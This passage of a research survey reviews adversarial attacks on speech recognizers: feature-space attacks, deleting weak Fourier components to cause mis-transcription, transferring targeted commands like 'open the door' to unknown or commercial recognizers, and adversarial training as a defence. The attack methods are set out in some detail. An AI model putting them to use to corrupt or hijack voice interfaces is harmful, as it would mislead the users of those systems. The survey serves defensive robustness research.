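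Adversarial training gave similar results in Mandarin, where the surrogate was a Whisper-small model fine-tuned on AISHELL-1's development recordings. Standard adversarial training lowered the character error rate from 69.01% to 15.08% under PGD and from 94.47% to 5.93% under the muting prefix. Under the feature attack, the four trained defenses lowered the rate from 72.25% to between 65.49% and 66.57%.

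Some of the Mandarin figures are hard to believe. After AudioPure, unattacked speech had an error rate of 27.67%, while the same speech with a muting prefix had only 5.96%. The Mandarin rates for the attack that uses gradients from nearby points are also 1.032 times the English rates, to within 0.01 points, in seven of the eight defended columns. Separate measurements would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Liao and colleagues use that attack as their baseline when they claim an average advantage of 31.3 points over other attacks on adversarially trained models in Mandarin, so that claim needs checking.

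### Listeners and playback in a room

Ten volunteers compared 100 pairs of original and attacked clips and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they heard the attacked clips alone, they found no significant distortion in 92% of them. They transcribed the attacked speech with a WER of 5.47%, so the words remained clear to people.

The comparison included no pairs of identical clips, which would have shown how often listeners report differences that don't exist. In Qin and colleagues' test, people called only 85% of identical pairs identical. The 86% could therefore be close to the best possible result, but ten listeners and a differently worded question make the two results only roughly comparable.

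Liao and colleagues played attacked versions of 100 English utterances from three speakers through a loudspeaker indoors and recorded them with smartphones. The WER was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered speech played the same way. This is surprising because earlier waveform attacks usually failed over the air unless the attacker simulated playback. Perhaps the feature changes resemble changes in pronunciation, which a room preserves better than finely tuned noise. But they don't name the recognizer, give the distance or reverberation time, or report playback results for defended models.

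### Deleting the quiet parts of speech

An attacker can also remove sound. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, suspected that recognizers rely on weak components of speech that human listeners don't need. Their attack requires neither gradients nor a surrogate model. It splits the audio into frequency components with a Fourier transform, deletes every component below a threshold and rebuilds the sound from the rest. A binary search adjusts the threshold in at most 15 queries, raising it if the recognizer still gets the words right and lowering it otherwise. A second version uses components derived from the recording itself instead of fixed frequencies.

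Researchers tested an attack on recordings of 1,000 common English words, using five recognizers, including two from Google and one from Facebook. The attack eventually succeeded on at least 85% of the words for every recognizer, while the audio stayed comprehensible by the researchers' measure. Changing a single speech sound within a sentence could also cause errors in the words after it. In one example, Facebook's recognizer transcribed "masquerade parties tax one's imagination" as "stop".

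Single words are easy to attack because the recognizer has no context for correcting its errors, which may be why the attack did much less harm to whole sentences in Olivier and Raj's tests.

In a telephone test, 61 participants correctly transcribed 98% of the unaltered speech and 90% of the altered speech. The difference ($p=0.024$) was not significant at the researchers' threshold of $p<0.01$, but it would be at the more common threshold of 0.05.

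Deleting components of the audio is mathematically the same as adding their negative, so a waveform budget can include this attack. A 30 dB budget covers deletions that remove up to a thousandth of the energy. The more damaging deletions remove more than that, but a model that resisted every perturbation at 15 dB would also resist many of them.

Abdullah and colleagues also tried adversarial training in a small experiment. They trained one model to recognize ten keywords, then trained five more on speech with its weakest components removed, using a threshold set as a percentage of the strongest component.

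| Deletion threshold in training | None | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 32% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered speech | 85% | 78.6% | 70.2% | 57.2% | 47.4% | 37.8% |

The five models were less sensitive to the attack but also much less accurate. The researchers concluded that adversarial training may help somewhat, but that recognizers need more substantial defenses. They cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the result because they tested only 20 recordings per keyword and used a very conservative limit for what people could understand.

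They don't state whether the training included unaltered speech. If it did not, adding some might have preserved much of the accuracy. Dompteur lost little accuracy when trained on speech with the inaudible parts removed, though it also removes those parts from the speech it transcribes.

In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues give another reason to doubt adversarial training against signal processing attacks. They argue that feature extraction can filter out the attacker's changes, so attacked and ordinary audio produce similar features and the model has nothing to learn from. This may apply to attacks that make a command sound like noise to people but keep its features similar. It can't explain attacks like the 2019 one, because if deleting weak components left the features unchanged, the transcript wouldn't change either.

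### Chosen sentences on an unknown recognizer

The attacks above only cause transcription errors. For the survey, Abdullah and colleagues tested whether audio altered to make one recognizer output a chosen sentence would also work on another. They trained nine DeepSpeech models that differed only in their random seed, and further models with the same seed. They selected 98 recordings that all nine transcribed correctly and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 1,000 steps with 11 target phrases, such as "open the door".

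None of the 17,243 attacks that succeeded on the surrogates transferred to other models. The target phrase was not among the ten most likely transcripts on those models. About 240,000 louder examples generated with PGD also failed to transfer, including to models with the same seed.

The survey attributes these failures to tiny random differences in how graphics cards carry out the training, which lead to different weights even with the same seed. Different weights alone do not explain why the attacks failed, since attacks on image classifiers often transfer between networks with different weights and even different designs. The strict definition of success is probably more important, because an attack succeeds only if the second model transcribes every word of the target correctly.

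A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers used the recognizer's second most likely transcript as the target, which usually differs only slightly from the correct one. With this target, 6.5% of the quiet attacks and 40% of the louder ones transferred. The louder attacks had raised the surrogate's confidence in the target. For the third most likely transcript, the rates were 3% and 31%. Transfer is therefore possible when the target is close to what was said and the attacker goes well past the point where the surrogate first outputs the target.

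Abdullah and colleagues concluded that white-box attacks posed little threat to real products because attackers rarely have the models' weights. They suspected that models fine-tuned from public ones were an exception, and later experiments with Wav2Vec2 and Whisper confirmed that attacks often transfer to such models.

Later researchers made transfer easier by trying to change less than a whole sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *TransAudio*, changed one word at a time. Their attack first alters the part of the recording where the word belongs, then adjusts the whole recording. To insert or substitute a word, it starts from synthetic speech of the new word. They also fine-tuned the surrogate so that its gradients would depend more on real speech and less on the peculiarities of one model. The table shows success rates on three commercial services, first for English and then for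 Mandarin.

| Service | Delete a word | Insert a word | Substitute a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 80 / 29% | 11 / 3% | 6 / 5% |
| Tencent | 78 / 27% | 26 / 18% | 3 / 6% |
| Alibaba | 77 / 13% | 12 / 18% | 5 / 18% |

Only deletion in English worked reliably, and it is close to an untargeted attack on one word. The noise was loud, with a cap of 0.06 and an SNR of about 5 dB for deletions in LibriSpeech recordings. Qi and colleagues report no comparison with random noise of that strength, which might hide some words by itself. They also counted a deletion as successful if the word disappeared, and an insertion or substitution if the new word appeared, even if the rest of the sentence changed.

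Jin and colleagues started from targeted attacks on DeepSpeech 2 and also optimized the noise to make the recording's lower-layer WavLM features resemble those of a real recording of the target sentence. Lower layers worked better than higher ones, probably because they describe basic sound patterns that different recognizers share. The addition raised the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack from 29.5% to 60% on Whisper-large-v3 and from 12.5% to 38.5% on Alibaba's service.

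Here, however, "success" means that more than half of the characters differed from the original transcript. Jin and colleagues leave better transfer of targeted attacks to future work. Their attacks were also easy to hear, with an SNR of about 9 dB and an estimated quality of 1.7 out of 5. These newer methods make it easier to corrupt an unknown recognizer's transcripts, but they provide little evidence that such a recognizer can be made to output a sentence of the attacker's choice.

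### Training on changes to features

A developer could put the feature attack into the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_F\le\rho\|E(x)\|_F} L\big(\theta,\,V(E(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The projection is as easy as it is for an SNR budget, and the encoder processes each clean recording only once. Each attack step then needs a forward and backward pass through both the vocoder and the recognizer.

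Liao and colleagues needed about 10 seconds per utterance to run a 50-step attack on an L20 graphics card. The 100-hour part of LibriSpeech has about 28,500 utterances, so generating attacks for one epoch would take about 79 hours. Seven-step attacks would take about 11 hours if the time is proportional to the number of steps. That is practical for fine-tuning, but training on attacks with so few steps may again leave the model vulnerable to attacks with more.

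This training would probably help against attacks that use the same encoder and vocoder. But an attacker could choose another pair or return to ordinary noise, so the developer would have to train against several kinds of attack, each with its own drawbacks. The effect on benign WER is unknown.

The correct transcript is also less certain than with quiet noise. A large enough feature change could turn one word into another even to a human listener, and training on it would then teach the recognizer to ignore a real difference. The volunteers' WER of 5.47% suggests that this is rare at $\rho=0.1$, but those attacks targeted an undefended model. As the recognizer learns to resist the easy changes, the attack may increasingly produce changes that alter the words people hear, so a developer would have to keep checking samples by ear.

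Liao and colleagues call for adversarial training beyond the waveform but did not try it. WAPAT comes close by adding adversarial noise to phoneme vectors, but it doesn't turn the result back into audio. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a recognizer on resynthesized attacks. A faster first step would be to run the feature attack on existing defended models, using their own weights. At the speed reported for Whisper-small, attacking 100 test recordings would take less than 20 minutes.
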